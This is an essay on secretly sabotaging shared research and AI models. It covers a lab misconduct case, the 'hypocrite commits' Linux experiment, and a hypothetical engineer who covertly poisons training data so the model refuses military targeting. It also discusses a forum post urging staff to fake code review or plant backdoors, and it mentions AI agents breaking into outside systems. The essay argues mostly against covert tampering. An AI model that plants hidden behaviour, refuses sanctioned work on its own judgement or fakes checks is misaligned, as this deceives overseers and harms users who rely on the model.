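Biologists had dealt with secret sabotage fourteen years earlier. Vipul Bhrigu, a postdoctoral researcher in a cancer laboratory at the University of Michigan Medical School, spoiled a colleague's experiments for several months. According to *Research integrity* (Maher, 2010), he did it "in order to get ahead", and a hidden camera exposed him.

The US government published its finding in the Federal Register notice *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2011). The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by US health agencies, reviewed the university's investigation and agreed with it. Bhrigu had tampered with the materials for five experiments that detect proteins, switched the labels on four dishes of cells, and added ethanol to the liquid in which his colleague was growing cells, to kill the cells. He denied everything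 to the university police until they told him they had him on video, and then he confessed.

ORI treated those months of deception as an aggravating factor. It barred him for three years from federal contracts and grants, and from advising the Public Health Service. A Michigan court had already convicted him of malicious destruction of property, a misdemeanour, and ordered him to pay for the ruined materials.

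Nobody disputes that he deserved some penalty, but people disagree about whether he committed *research misconduct*, which US federal rules define narrowly as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research. Fabrication is inventing data. Falsification is manipulating research materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, "such that the research is not accurately represented in the research record". An institution must also prove, on the balance of evidence, that the conduct departed significantly from what researchers in the field accept and that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest error does not count.

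ORI classified Bhrigu's sabotage as falsification. The philosopher Lisa Rasmussen argued in 2014 that this was ill-considered and set a troubling precedent. She compared Bhrigu with others who had tampered with research and revisited a 1990s dispute over what the definition of research misconduct should include.

The Public Health Service's older rule had a catch-all clause for other practices that "seriously deviate" from what scientists commonly accept, and many scientists thought it dangerously vague. In 1995 a federal commission proposed to define misconduct as misappropriation, interference and misrepresentation. Interference meant taking or damaging another researcher's materials without permission, which would have fitted Bhrigu's case exactly. Scientific societies opposed the scheme, and in 2000 the government settled on fabrication, falsification and plagiarism alone, with no category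 for sabotage. ORI's finding against Bhrigu brought sabotage back through interpretation. In its notice, ORI wrote that his acts "seriously deviated" from accepted practice, which is the language of the abandoned catch-all.

The text of the rule gives another reason for doubt, which applies to the ethanol but not to the labels. When Bhrigu switched the labels on the dishes, he made his colleague's record false, because what she wrote down for one set of cells belonged to another. When he poured in ethanol, her cells died, and if she wrote that they had died, that was true. She was wrong about the cause, but a scientist can be wrong about a cause without anybody having falsified anything. ORI found that the ethanol had also led to false results in the record, but it did not explain how.

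The precedent also makes guilt depend partly on luck. If someone poisons a colleague's cells with ethanol, and the colleague smells it and throws the cells out before recording anything, the malice is the same but no research record is wrong. On ORI's reading, it is hard to see what would count as falsification.

Still, there are good arguments for the finding. The definition expressly mentions manipulating materials, and it doesn't require that the same person write up the result. False data mislead other scientists just as much no matter who put them there. It would also be odd if a researcher who changed a number in his own notebook faced federal sanctions, while one who secretly filled a colleague's notebook with wrong numbers only had to pay for the chemicals. ORI's finding was well supported for the labels but harder to justify for the ethanol, and Rasmussen's worry about the precedent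 seems right.

The government revised the rule in September 2024, and institutions have had to follow the new version since the start of 2026. The revision does not settle the argument, because the wording on falsification is the same and sabotage is still not a category of its own. But it defines the mental states, and acting intentionally now means acting with the aim of carrying out the act. That slightly favours ORI, since Bhrigu plainly aimed to spoil the materials, whether or not he cared what his colleague then reported.

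### False patches for the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and, inside Android, most phones. Like a shared AI system, it has no single owner, and many people depend on it. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, by emailing it to a public list, and the maintainer of that part of the code decides whether to accept it.

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and his supervisor Kangjie Lu tested whether the Linux kernel's reviewers would catch a saboteur. Using false names, they submitted small patches that looked like fixes but contained flaws, which they called "hypocrite commits". By their account, they told the maintainer about the flaw as soon as he approved a patch, supplied a correct fix, and let nothing harmful into the kernel. The kernel's technical advisory board later traced five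 patches to two false identities. One patch was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account. Another was meant to contain a bug but turned out to be correct. The other three had real bugs, and maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because they had noticed the bug.

The researchers had not consulted the university's ethics board before the study because they thought they were studying a process, not people. When they applied afterwards, the board decided that the study was not human research and sent them a letter of exemption. Under US rules a human subject is a living person *about whom* a researcher obtains information, and Wu and Lu had collected nothing personal. Many kernel developers found the decision absurd, since the researchers had deceived particular people and watched how they reacted. The board may have read its rules reasonably, but those rules protect the people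 in a study, and the developers were also worried about the kernel.

Wu and Lu's experiment resembles the approved blind tests in which researchers plant a hidden loyalty for auditors to find, but nobody responsible for the kernel had approved it. They could have asked one or two senior maintainers to approve the test and keep it secret from the reviewers.

The reaction came in April 2021, after another doctoral student in Lu's group sent in patches that the maintainers found useless. The student said that a new analysis tool had produced them, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, who looks after the kernel's stable releases, took them for a further experiment. Kroah-Hartman announced that he would reject all future contributions from the university and proposed removing the earlier ones. The computer science department suspended the research. The researchers apologised within days, then withdrew their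 paper from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference that had already accepted it. They wrote that they should have worked with the kernel's developers from the start, and that they did not want the paper to stand as a model of how to do such research.

Volunteers then reviewed 435 earlier contributions from the university. They found 349 correct and 39 in need of repair, and most of the others had already been fixed or no longer mattered. The advisory board told the university it could resume contributing if an experienced developer checked its patches before submission.

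### Which rule fits a tampered model?

If a US health grant had paid for the Goku project, and everything the former colleagues allege is true, an American university would probably have found research misconduct, with the Bhrigu case as precedent. By their account, someone manipulated the research equipment and processes, and the team recorded failures and attributed them to the wrong causes. The alleged substitution of PixArt would be even easier to classify as misconduct and would need no precedent, because the team mistook one model's pictures for another's results. The federal definition works well when tampering corrupts a reported result.

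The definition mostly does not cover a secret change to a model's behaviour alone, such as the one made by the researcher who slipped three hundred conversations about trains into a post-training dataset. She spoils no experiment, because the finished model really does lean towards trains and testers who measure this will record accurate numbers. Her colleagues are wrong about what went into the model, which is serious when they vouch for it to customers, but the model is a product and not a record of findings. A lawyer might argue that the lab's internal notes on the dataset are a research record, and the argument would be stronger if the lab had published a paper describing the data. It would be strongest if she had altered a safety evaluation, since a reported result would then be false.

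ORI's authority also depends on funding. It could act against Bhrigu because the National Cancer Institute had paid for the work. Companies generally train their large models with their own money, and a ban on federal grants would matter little to an engineer backed by venture capital. The main rule for company staff is usually the employment contract. It can cover secret tampering whether or not data were falsified, and the Beijing court could find a breach without considering that question. But a contract protects the employer, and the colleagues who stayed up at night in three cities and the users of a biased model are not parties to it.

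The kernel's maintainers came closest to addressing whether colleagues can still rely on a person's contributions, which is the question that matters for a shared AI system. They could also act at once, without needing a funder or a contract. But their remedy was crude because it applied to an entire university, including people who had never heard of hypocrite commits, and most of the work they proposed to remove was sound.

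Institutions gave almost no weight to motive, even though Wu and Lu had wanted to make Linux safer. ORI had to show that Bhrigu acted deliberately, but his ambition did not matter. Tian says he was defending his colleagues, but that probably did not help him much, since a claim for breach of contract does not normally depend on the reason for the breach. Someone who secretly alters a model for a good cause should expect similar treatment.

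The cases also differ in what a future employer can find out. ORI published Bhrigu's name, what he did and how long the penalty would last. ByteDance addressed its notice to its own staff and identified Tian only by his surname, and the judgment against him is unpublished. In their statement, Tian's former colleagues ask investors and partners to talk to people who worked on the project and to check the original records.

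## Can it be right to change a shared model in secret for the public good?

An institution judging secret tampering has reason to discount the tamperer's motive, because anyone who gets caught can claim a good one. The person deciding whether to tamper is in a different position, since she may believe that her employer is about to do serious harm and may have access to the model that would cause it.

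Imagine a company that sells one general-purpose AI model to hospitals, schools, software firms and governments. Its management agrees to let a country's armed forces use the model to choose people to target with drone strikes. Its lawyers think this is legal, and its directors have approved it. An engineer who prepares post-training data expects the model to pick the wrong people and busy officers to approve its choices without checking them. She tells her manager, who replies that the matter is closed. So she adds to the next training set a few hundred examples in which the model declines to select anyone for attack, and tells nobody what they are for. The new model refuses the armed forces' requests, and her colleagues conclude that they trained it to be too cautious.

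She makes the change secretly and on her own, but it is about as sympathetic as such a change can be. She gains nothing from it, and the model refuses openly, so the officers know they have no answer and must decide some other way. If she had trained it to return plausible but wrong lists, people could die because an officer trusted one.

### What the change does to other people

Testers will describe the model to management, and managers will describe it to customers, without knowing that they are vouching for an account the engineer knows is false. Others will spend days looking for a fault that doesn't exist, and a colleague who wrote honest safety data may get the blame.

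She has also broken an agreement. The company gave her access to the training data on the understanding that she would use it for the agreed work and say what she had put in. She was not asked to approve of every customer. Her colleagues accepted the same terms, and they rely on each other to follow them because none of them can check all the data.

A secret change can also harm users, because habits that a model learns in training can spread to other situations, as OpenAI found with its goblins. A model that has learned to refuse targeting may also refuse to help a historian who asks how bomber crews chose their targets, or a charity that clears mines. Users rarely have a say in how a company trains its model, but if the change isn't secret, their complaints can reach someone who knows about it and can reverse it.

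Most seriously, secrecy prevents others from correcting the engineer if she is wrong. For example, the armed forces might go back to an older system that kills more bystanders. A colleague who had read about that system could have told her so, but he doesn't know there is anything to discuss. Secrecy also does harm if she is right. The company sees a fault and will probably train the model on new examples to make it comply, so she will have gained only a delay, and nobody will have heard her reasons.

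### "Stop doing good work"

In 2026 OpenAI's staff faced a question close to hers. The company had agreed to a contract with the US military after Anthropic had refused, on ethical grounds, to help make automated weapons and mass surveillance systems. *OpenAI employees*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, urged OpenAI's staff to stay and do bad work rather than resign. According to the post, Anthropic had wanted a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, while OpenAI's contract required only as much human oversight as the law did, and the government could decide for itself what was lawful. The post suggested that staff overlook bugs, skip the review of AI-written code or pretend to do it, ignore a water leak, and spend their time on office politics. If something went wrong, they could blame a colleague who had recently left.

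Many readers objected, mostly to the dishonesty. One wrote that every contract contains an unwritten clause, "I am not trying to screw you over with this agreement", and that employees implicitly assure their colleagues every day that they are on the same team. He argued that people who think OpenAI is doing harm can leave, and that AI engineers find other jobs easily. Another commenter said that doing harmful work because it pays also wrongs people for one's own convenience. The reply was that this would be a hard dilemma if there were no honourable way out, but employees can quit.

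That reply is good but incomplete. Quitting ends the engineer's own part in the strikes, but they go ahead with somebody else preparing the data. If she cares mainly about the people the strikes endanger, quitting may seem to her honourable but more a way of protecting herself than them.

The post's defenders offered two arguments that bear on her case. One commenter argued that an employee is paid for particular work and does not promise to serve the chief executive's aims. He added that he saw himself as on his colleagues' team, not necessarily the company's. This view of employment is reasonable and may excuse someone who does the minimum, but it doesn't excuse the engineer, because she deceives her colleagues.

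The other argument was that OpenAI had broken the bargain first. People had joined a philanthropic project for the benefit of humanity, which then became a profit-seeking company and later took on military work, so they had done their earlier work under false pretences. A critic of the post conceded that this was "a legit point", but thought that anyone calling for sabotage should set out such broken promises in detail, since people can say of any unpopular company that everyone agrees it is bad.

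Suppose the engineer joined her company because it had promised its staff in writing that its models would never choose human targets. By breaking that promise, the company loses much of its claim on her loyalty. She could fairly refuse to work on the contract, leave without notice, or campaign against it. But the company's breach can release her only from what she owes the company. She still has the same obligations to the tester at the next desk and the hospitals that use the model, because they broke no promise to her.

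People in a dispute rarely agree on who broke trust first. A defender of the post compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or betray each other, and said it is foolish to keep cooperating with a player who keeps betraying you. Someone replied that in a variant where players sometimes make moves they didn't intend, cooperating feels as if the other side is betraying you over and over. Similarly, when a company changes its policy after an honest argument among its directors, employees several levels down may think it lied.

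The most useful comment in the thread distinguished two kinds of resistance that the post had conflated. In a work-to-rule or pen-down protest, staff do only what their contracts require. Other acts are "dishonest or worse", such as putting backdoors into code or getting competent people fired. The commenter thought that employees could protest in the first way without outright lying and that doing so was probably justified against an evil employer, but that going further was dubious, at least in this case. He admitted that a CIA sabotage manual complicates this distinction, because it recommends many office tactics that involve no outright lie and presumably work very well. He guessed that these should be allowed.

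It is better to ask whether the engineer could tell her manager what she was doing without defeating the purpose than to ask whether she is lying. Openly refusing to prepare data for the targeting contract passes this test, because the manager can still argue with her, give the work to someone else or dismiss her. The secret training examples fail it completely. Several of the post's suggestions also fail, including pretending to review code, which leaves colleagues relying on a check that never took place.

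Others doubted that the plan would achieve anything. One wrote that if some people stop doing good work while others carry on, the system gets less safe without getting slower. Another thought that damaging OpenAI would only help competitors who cared less about safety. A third disagreed, arguing that the industry is like a race, which must last longer if two of the three fastest runners are taken out. Who is right depends on how much the remaining companies care about safety and how far behind they are. The engineer's case is simpler, because the armed forces need only one willing supplier. If a rival's model is choosing targets within a month, deceiving her colleagues has gained only a month's delay.

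One commenter had considered joining OpenAI intending to do a bad job, and had narrowly decided against it. He thought turning against an employer partway through a job taken in good faith would be far worse, because everyone he ever dealt with would have to wonder whether they were next, and he would have to wonder about himself. He would do that only if the fate of the world were at stake and he were much more confident than he was.

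### Open disobedience and covert resistance

Philosophers have mostly discussed principled rule-breaking by citizens against governments. The standard account is Rawls's, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his book *A Theory of Justice*. He defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious political act, contrary to law, that usually aims to change the law or the government's policies. People who practise it act openly and with fair notice. Their openness is part of their appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and it is also evidence of their sincerity. Rawls writes that to be completely open and nonviolent is "to give bond of one's sincerity", since it is hard to convince other people that one acts from conscience, or even to be sure of it oneself.

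An engineer who secretly changes a shared model gives no guarantee of her good intentions. She faces no penalty unless someone catches her, and nobody can tell her apart from a person who made the same change for a rival company's money.

Rawls does not say that secret disobedience is always wrong, however. He has a separate category, conscientious refusal, for disobeying an order directed at oneself, as when a soldier rejects a command that breaks the moral law of war. If the person hides their disobedience, he calls it *conscientious evasion*. His example is secretly breaking fugitive slave laws, which he hardly meant to condemn. He also accepts that militant resistance is sometimes justified against a deeply unjust system. His conditions for disobedience apply to a society that is nearly just.

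Two of those conditions are also useful outside politics. Rawls wanted people to reserve civil disobedience for injustices that are clear to everybody, such as denying a minority the vote. He preferred to leave judgements that depend on statistics, speculative theories and "plain hunch" to the ordinary political process, because self-interest and prejudice are hard to keep out of them. The engineer's worry is partly of this kind, since it depends on the model's error rate, how carefully officers check its choices and what they would use instead. She would need no statistics to see the injustice if the contract asked the model to pick people out by their religion.

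He also pointed out that if one group may disobey, so may every other group with an equally good case, and that if they all do so at once they may damage institutions they all value. His solution was for the groups to coordinate, which people who make secret changes cannot do. For example, a colleague of the engineer's might be convinced that soldiers will die for lack of good targeting, and secretly add examples that teach the model to comply. Neither of them would know about the other's changes, and nor would the managers who are supposed to be responsible for the model. Its conduct in war would then depend on which of the two had added more data.

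A company is not a state, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* notes that later philosophers have extended the idea to private targets such as banks, laboratories and universities. Rawls thought that joining a private association creates obligations to its other members, provided its aims are legitimate and its arrangements fair. An engineer who thinks her company meets neither condition could argue that she has no such obligation, but she would still need a separate argument about the hospitals.

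Delmas (2018), in *A Duty to Resist*, goes much further than Rawls. She argues that people have a duty to resist injustice and may sometimes fulfil it through *uncivil disobedience*, which covers acts that are covert, evasive, anonymous, violent or deliberately offensive. Her examples include leaks and attacks that knock websites offline. She counts both legal and illegal acts as resistance, whether visible or hidden. In her account, officials can resist too, and the target can be a corporation.

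The case for secrecy is clearest when resisters aim to prevent a wrong rather than send a message. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *A Duty to Resist* mentions the people who helped runaway slaves reach free states or Canada. Giving fair notice would have delivered the runaways to their pursuers. The engineer can make the same argument. If she announces her examples, the company will delete them, so she keeps quiet because her plan requires it, not because she is afraid. This is her best argument, and Rawls's remarks about sincerity do not answer it.

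But Delmas allows that other considerations can outweigh the duty, and that people have discretion over when and how to fulfil it. The duty forbids inaction that amounts to supporting an unjust status quo, but it does not require heroic sacrifice. Northeastern University's *A Duty to Resist*, a summary of the book, states that "principle alone does not justify lawbreaking". The comparison with the runaways is also weak because the people who hid them lied to slave-catchers, who had no right to the truth in that matter, whereas the engineer lies to colleagues who have done nothing to forfeit it. She also alters a product that many strangers use, while the lies told to protect the runaways altered nothing that the rest of the town depended on.

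Some philosophers take a middle position, that a covert act can still count as civil disobedience if the person takes responsibility for it afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Edward Snowden, who covertly copied and leaked secret documents about US surveillance, then gave his name and defended what he had done. The engineer could likewise explain herself once the model has refused its first request. That would be much better than staying silent, because her colleagues could then check her work and respond. But Snowden's leak could not be undone, whereas a company that learns what is wrong with its model can retrain it or go back to the old one. If she plans to explain herself eventually, secrecy would only delay that fix by a few weeks.

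O'Leary (2010), in *Guerrilla Employees*, uses the term *guerrilla government* for career public servants who work against their superiors' wishes, usually behind the scenes. A researcher who secretly changes a shared model for the public good does something similar. Nextgov's *Leaders urged to manage dissent* (2006), a report on the first edition of O'Leary's *The ethics of dissent*, gives the example of Mark Felt, the FBI's second-highest official during the Watergate investigation. The catalogue entry for the latest edition (O'Leary, 2020) describes guerrillas ranging from "constructive contributors" to "deviant destroyers". In her lecture *The New Guerrilla Government*, O'Leary credits them with professional credibility and a readiness to explore new ideas, but warns that nobody regulates them and that they sometimes miss the big picture and promote policies that don't fit the system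 as a whole.

That last risk applies almost literally to an AI model, because the engineer sees only her own part of the training data. Another team may already have added safeguards for the military contract, such as a rule that the model must show its evidence for every name. Her examples could keep those safeguards from ever being used.

Nextgov describes guerrilla government as a problem of employees who act covertly because they have no freedom to voice disagreement. In the University of Kansas' *How public organizations can manage dissent to avoid possible leaks, 'guerrilla government'* (2017), O'Leary predicted that the more President Trump clamped down on career officials, the worse the problem would get. *Leading with dissent* (Cox, 2025), a study of why public employees dissent, likewise suggests that leaders who encourage dissent and listen to it may face less guerrilla government.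 The engineer's manager, who closed the matter in one sentence, helped bring about her secret change. That gives the company a reason to change how it treats objections, but it doesn't make her right about the drones. The next section looks at whether open channels work.

### The unilateralist's curse

All the arguments in the researcher's favour assume that she has judged the harm correctly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a reason to doubt this, even for intelligent people with entirely good intentions.

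"The Unilateralist's Curse" draws an analogy with auctions. When many people bid for something of uncertain value, the winner is usually the one who has overestimated it most, and so tends to pay too much. Similarly, when any one of several people could act alone in a way that affects everyone, the person who acts will be the one most optimistic about the action.

Suppose a secret change to a model would do more harm than good, so that its true value is −1 on some scale. Several researchers could make the change, and each estimates its value honestly but imperfectly. Their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the estimates fall within one point of the true value. Each researcher acts if their own estimate is above zero, which happens only if they overestimate the value by more than one point. The probability *p* of this is about 16% for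 each researcher.

With one researcher, the harmful change therefore happens 16% of the time. With *N* researchers, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is 58% for five people and 97% for twenty. The harm comes from letting the most mistaken person decide, even though nobody in the example is selfish, careless or biased.

If each proposal also needs approval from a reviewer who has not seen it before and who makes an independent estimate with the same kind of error, a harmful proposal gets through only when both people make the same mistake. This happens about 2.5% of the time (0.16 × 0.16). The table compares the two arrangements and includes a good change worth +1.

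| People who could act | Harmful change, each acts alone | Harmful change, each needs a reviewer | Good change, each acts alone | Good change, each needs a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3% | 84% | 71% |
| 5 | 58% | 12% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20 | 97% | 40% | over 99% | over 99% |

Review blocks some good changes, as the top row shows. When only one person thinks of the good change, it goes through 71% of the time instead of 84%. This loss nearly disappears when several people might propose the same change, because a good idea that one reviewer wrongly rejects will probably come up again. But rejected bad ideas will probably come up again too, so twenty people, each with a different reviewer, still produce the harmful change 40% of the time. A lab would do better if reviewers could see that a colleague had already rejected the proposal.

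A person who has no reviewer can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by requiring a higher estimated value before she acts. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold, assuming that the true values of such actions are normally distributed around zero. If two people are able to act, each should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four are, only if it is above 1. So an engineer who thinks her change is "probably worth it on balance" should not make it if several colleagues have the same access.

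They also propose simpler rules. People can defer to an existing institution, hold a vote, or act only if they believe a majority would approve. They can keep their own opinions while doing so, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Holding a vote requires deciding who gets to vote, which here could be the engineers with access to the data, the whole staff, the users, or the people who live under the drones. The paper gives arguments for including everyone a decision affects. It also describes a country that wants a vote on a shared project but intends to go ahead whatever the result, and suggests that this may be unfair to the countries that would abide by the vote. An engineer does the same if she argues against the contract in a meeting while planning to sabotage it if she loses.

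One of the paper's historical examples shows how a careful person can get this wrong. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, fearing a German bomb, and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, but by then others had taken over the work.

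Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the curse already. He describes a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. She should almost certainly pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems. He worries more about rare disasters, lightly regulated areas and new technologies, and he says future AI combines all three. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who wants to add her own examples to a shared model's training. If she proposes them openly, other people can catch her mistakes before they do harm, and she loses that protection if she hides them.

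### Objections to the curse

The company may itself be the unilateralist. If five AI companies could supply the armed forces and four decline, the contract goes to the one with the most favourable view of it. Bostrom and colleagues note the same problem between countries. Obeying national law only moves the unilateralist's curse from individuals to countries, because the country most in favour of an action will be the one that permits it. The engineer could argue that she is correcting her employer's error. That gives her good reason to distrust the company's decision, but she would be answering one unchecked judgement with another, and hers would be harder to find.

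The figures above also assume that people's errors are independent, but colleagues read the same news, talk to each other and work for the same employer, so they may make the same mistakes. If half the variance in everyone's errors comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one of five people makes the harmful change falls from 58% to 41%, so the curse is somewhat weaker. Review is also less effective, because the reviewer is more likely to share the proposer's mistake, and the chance of a harmful change with review rises from 12% to 18%. If the errors were identical, five people would do no worse than one and a reviewer would add nothing. When half the variance is shared, review still cuts the risk by more than half, but a lab gets more from a reviewer who thinks differently from the proposer.

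Reviewers also have to be independent in practice. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the military contract is likely to approve any change that helps it, and a friend who shares the engineer's politics is likely to approve her examples. An executive who orders a change may also choose who reviews it. In each case the record lists two people, but the reviewer has not made an independent judgement.

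The most common objection is that groups are already too reluctant to act. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, lists people who did good by going against those around them, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false. The post argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the wish for promotion already hold people back, and that a principle of conformity would hold them back further. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and admit that if officials with the same clearance had voted, they would probably have told him to keep quiet. They reply that successful rebels may be more memorable than unsuccessful ones, and that a wider electorate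 might have backed him. They also accept that the curse may have done good on balance in periods when people deferred too much to authority.

The objection has some force in a company. A commenter under the post pointed out that the mathematics assumes everyone is acting for the common good. The engineer's nineteen colleagues have salaries, shares and visas to think about, so their silence is weaker evidence about the contract than the silence of nineteen disinterested people would be. But the list of heroes mixes people who spoke out with people who acted in secret. Semmelweis argued openly for handwashing, and Ellsberg leaked to make something public. Schindler and Tubman did work in secret, but he was saving people from murder and she was freeing them from slavery. The list therefore makes a good case for speaking out alone, but its case for acting alone in secret is much narrower. Another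 commenter advised, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which fits a research lab well.

The calculation also leaves out the deception and the lost chance of correction, because a change counts as +1 or −1 however it is made. Bostrom and colleagues say the curse is milder when people can undo an action. A secret change to a model is reversible in principle, but other people can't reverse it until they find out about it.

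### What the engineer should have done

Most critics on LessWrong would say that she should have resigned. The commenter who defended work-to-rule would let her stay and openly do no more than her employment contract requires, but would class the secret examples with backdoors. If the company had promised never to choose human targets, she could keep refusing the contract with a clear conscience and tell everyone why.

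On Rawls's view, she may refuse to help if she reasonably believes that the strikes would plainly violate the moral law of war, and she need not wait for an appeal to higher authority. This right covers withdrawing her own labour, but not adding examples to the training set that stop everyone else from doing the work, including people who have thought about it and disagree with her.

Delmas leaves the most room for what the engineer did, and would want to know how grave the injustice was, what else she could have tried and who else got hurt. The engineer had only spoken to one manager, once. Delmas thinks resistance at its best means organising with others, and twenty engineers who refused together would be much harder to replace than one. For O'Leary, the episode is also a failure of management, and the company should ask why a loyal employee thought sabotage was her only option. Bostrom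 and colleagues would tell the engineer that the more people could have done the same, the higher her standard for acting should have been.

None of these views clearly justifies the change as she made it, and on most of them it was wrong. That could change if the facts were bad enough. Suppose that the government has begun killing members of a minority, that the model will be used to find their addresses by Friday, and that the managers know this and have threatened anyone who talks. Rawls's conditions would no longer apply, because the society is nowhere near just. On Delmas's account, a covert change would probably be permissible and might even be required. The unilateralist's curse would hardly matter either. If stopping the model is worth +4 on the earlier scale, the chance that a given honest colleague would judge stopping it harmful is about one in 30,000.

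But that last figure also means that almost any honest colleague would agree with her. The clearer the case, the easier it should be to find a second person to check the plan, and the less she needs to act alone. Changing the model secretly and alone makes sense only if she has good reason to think that everyone she could ask is complicit or too frightened to answer, if she has no time to get help from outside, and if the change will prevent the harm. Even then, she should tell her colleagues and the users as soon as it is safe.

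The engineer in the original case has no such excuse, and her model is still running. She can refuse to help with the repair, but whatever she thinks of the contract, she should tell her colleagues what she added, so that the hospitals and schools get a model that somebody has checked.

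## What can a researcher who objects do openly?

The engineer who secretly trained her company's model to refuse military targeting had objected once, to one manager. A secret change is hard to defend when the problem could be addressed openly, so the case against her depends partly on how good her open options were.

### From review to resignation

Her least risky option was to object when colleagues reviewed the dataset for the contract. She could have written down what she expected to go wrong and asked for a test, such as comparing the model's choices with those of experienced officers on past cases. She could even have proposed her refusal examples openly. The reviewers would probably have said no, but they would have had to give a reason, and if the strikes later went wrong there would be a record of who knew what. Objecting would have lost her some goodwill, and the dataset's reviewers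 had no say over a contract that the directors had approved.

A researcher who refuses the task stays out of the work, but she may lose her job. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can fire them for any reason the law does not forbid. California forbids employers to punish an employee who refuses to take part in something illegal, but that would not help her much, because the company's lawyers think the contract is legal.

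A researcher whose manager won't listen can go to someone who doesn't report to him, such as a compliance officer, or use an anonymous hotline. This keeps the company's secrets inside the company and lets it fix the problem without embarrassment. Anonymity is hard to keep in a small team, though. If four people prepare the data and one of them has already complained, it will be obvious who wrote the report.

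The board can overrule management, but directors hear mostly from executives, and the executives at her lab had already approved what she objects to. She would need to bring the board new evidence, such as a measured error rate. A regulator can demand documents and act on behalf of people outside the lab as well as staff, but only if the harm falls within its remit. Journalists can report on harms outside that remit, but going to one would not change the model and would breach her confidentiality agreement, and innocent colleagues may come under suspicion when the lab looks for the source.

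A researcher who resigns can speak more freely, but she loses her salary, her access and sometimes her shares. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

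Resigning can also influence what AI companies do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Coxon's resignation was not the only cause, because AI agents had been breaking into outside systems for months and the public was already alarmed.

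### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. That leaves out much of what worries AI researchers, since a dangerous model may be perfectly legal. Lawmakers have started to fill the gap, unevenly:

| | California (SB 53) | Proposed US federal act | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending in Congress | Reporting tool open since November 2025; the AI Act extends whistleblower protection to breaches of the Act from August 2026 |
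| Whom it covers | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | People who learned of a breach through their work |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could allow theft | Breaches of the AI Act |
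| To whom | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to act | The employer's own channel or the authorities |
| The press | Not listed | Not listed | In limited cases |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the engineer's report would probably fall outside it if her customer is the US military. She may not be a "covered employee" either, because her job is preparing data, not managing risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the scope of that term ambiguous. It adds that all employees, not just covered ones, are protected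 when they report breaches of SB 53 itself, but only if California law governs their contracts.

The statute is better on procedure. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they must also send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any officer or director whom the report accuses, which is sensible. Under these rules, the engineer's manager could not have closed the matter in one sentence if her concern had qualified.

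The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would help more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. Its protection doesn't depend on a minimum number of deaths. An employee who wins would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and legal costs, and no contract could force the dispute into private arbitration. The bill borrows its burden of proof from an aviation safety law. The employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. In disputes about motive, that rule may matter more than the others.

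The bill, however, defines a security vulnerability as a lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI, by theft or other means, and doesn't mention tampering. So someone who finds that an executive has secretly altered a model would have to show that the change broke another federal law or created a substantial and specific danger. A mild political slant might not meet either condition.

Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January, its sponsors will have to start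 again in a Congress where Democrats hold both chambers.

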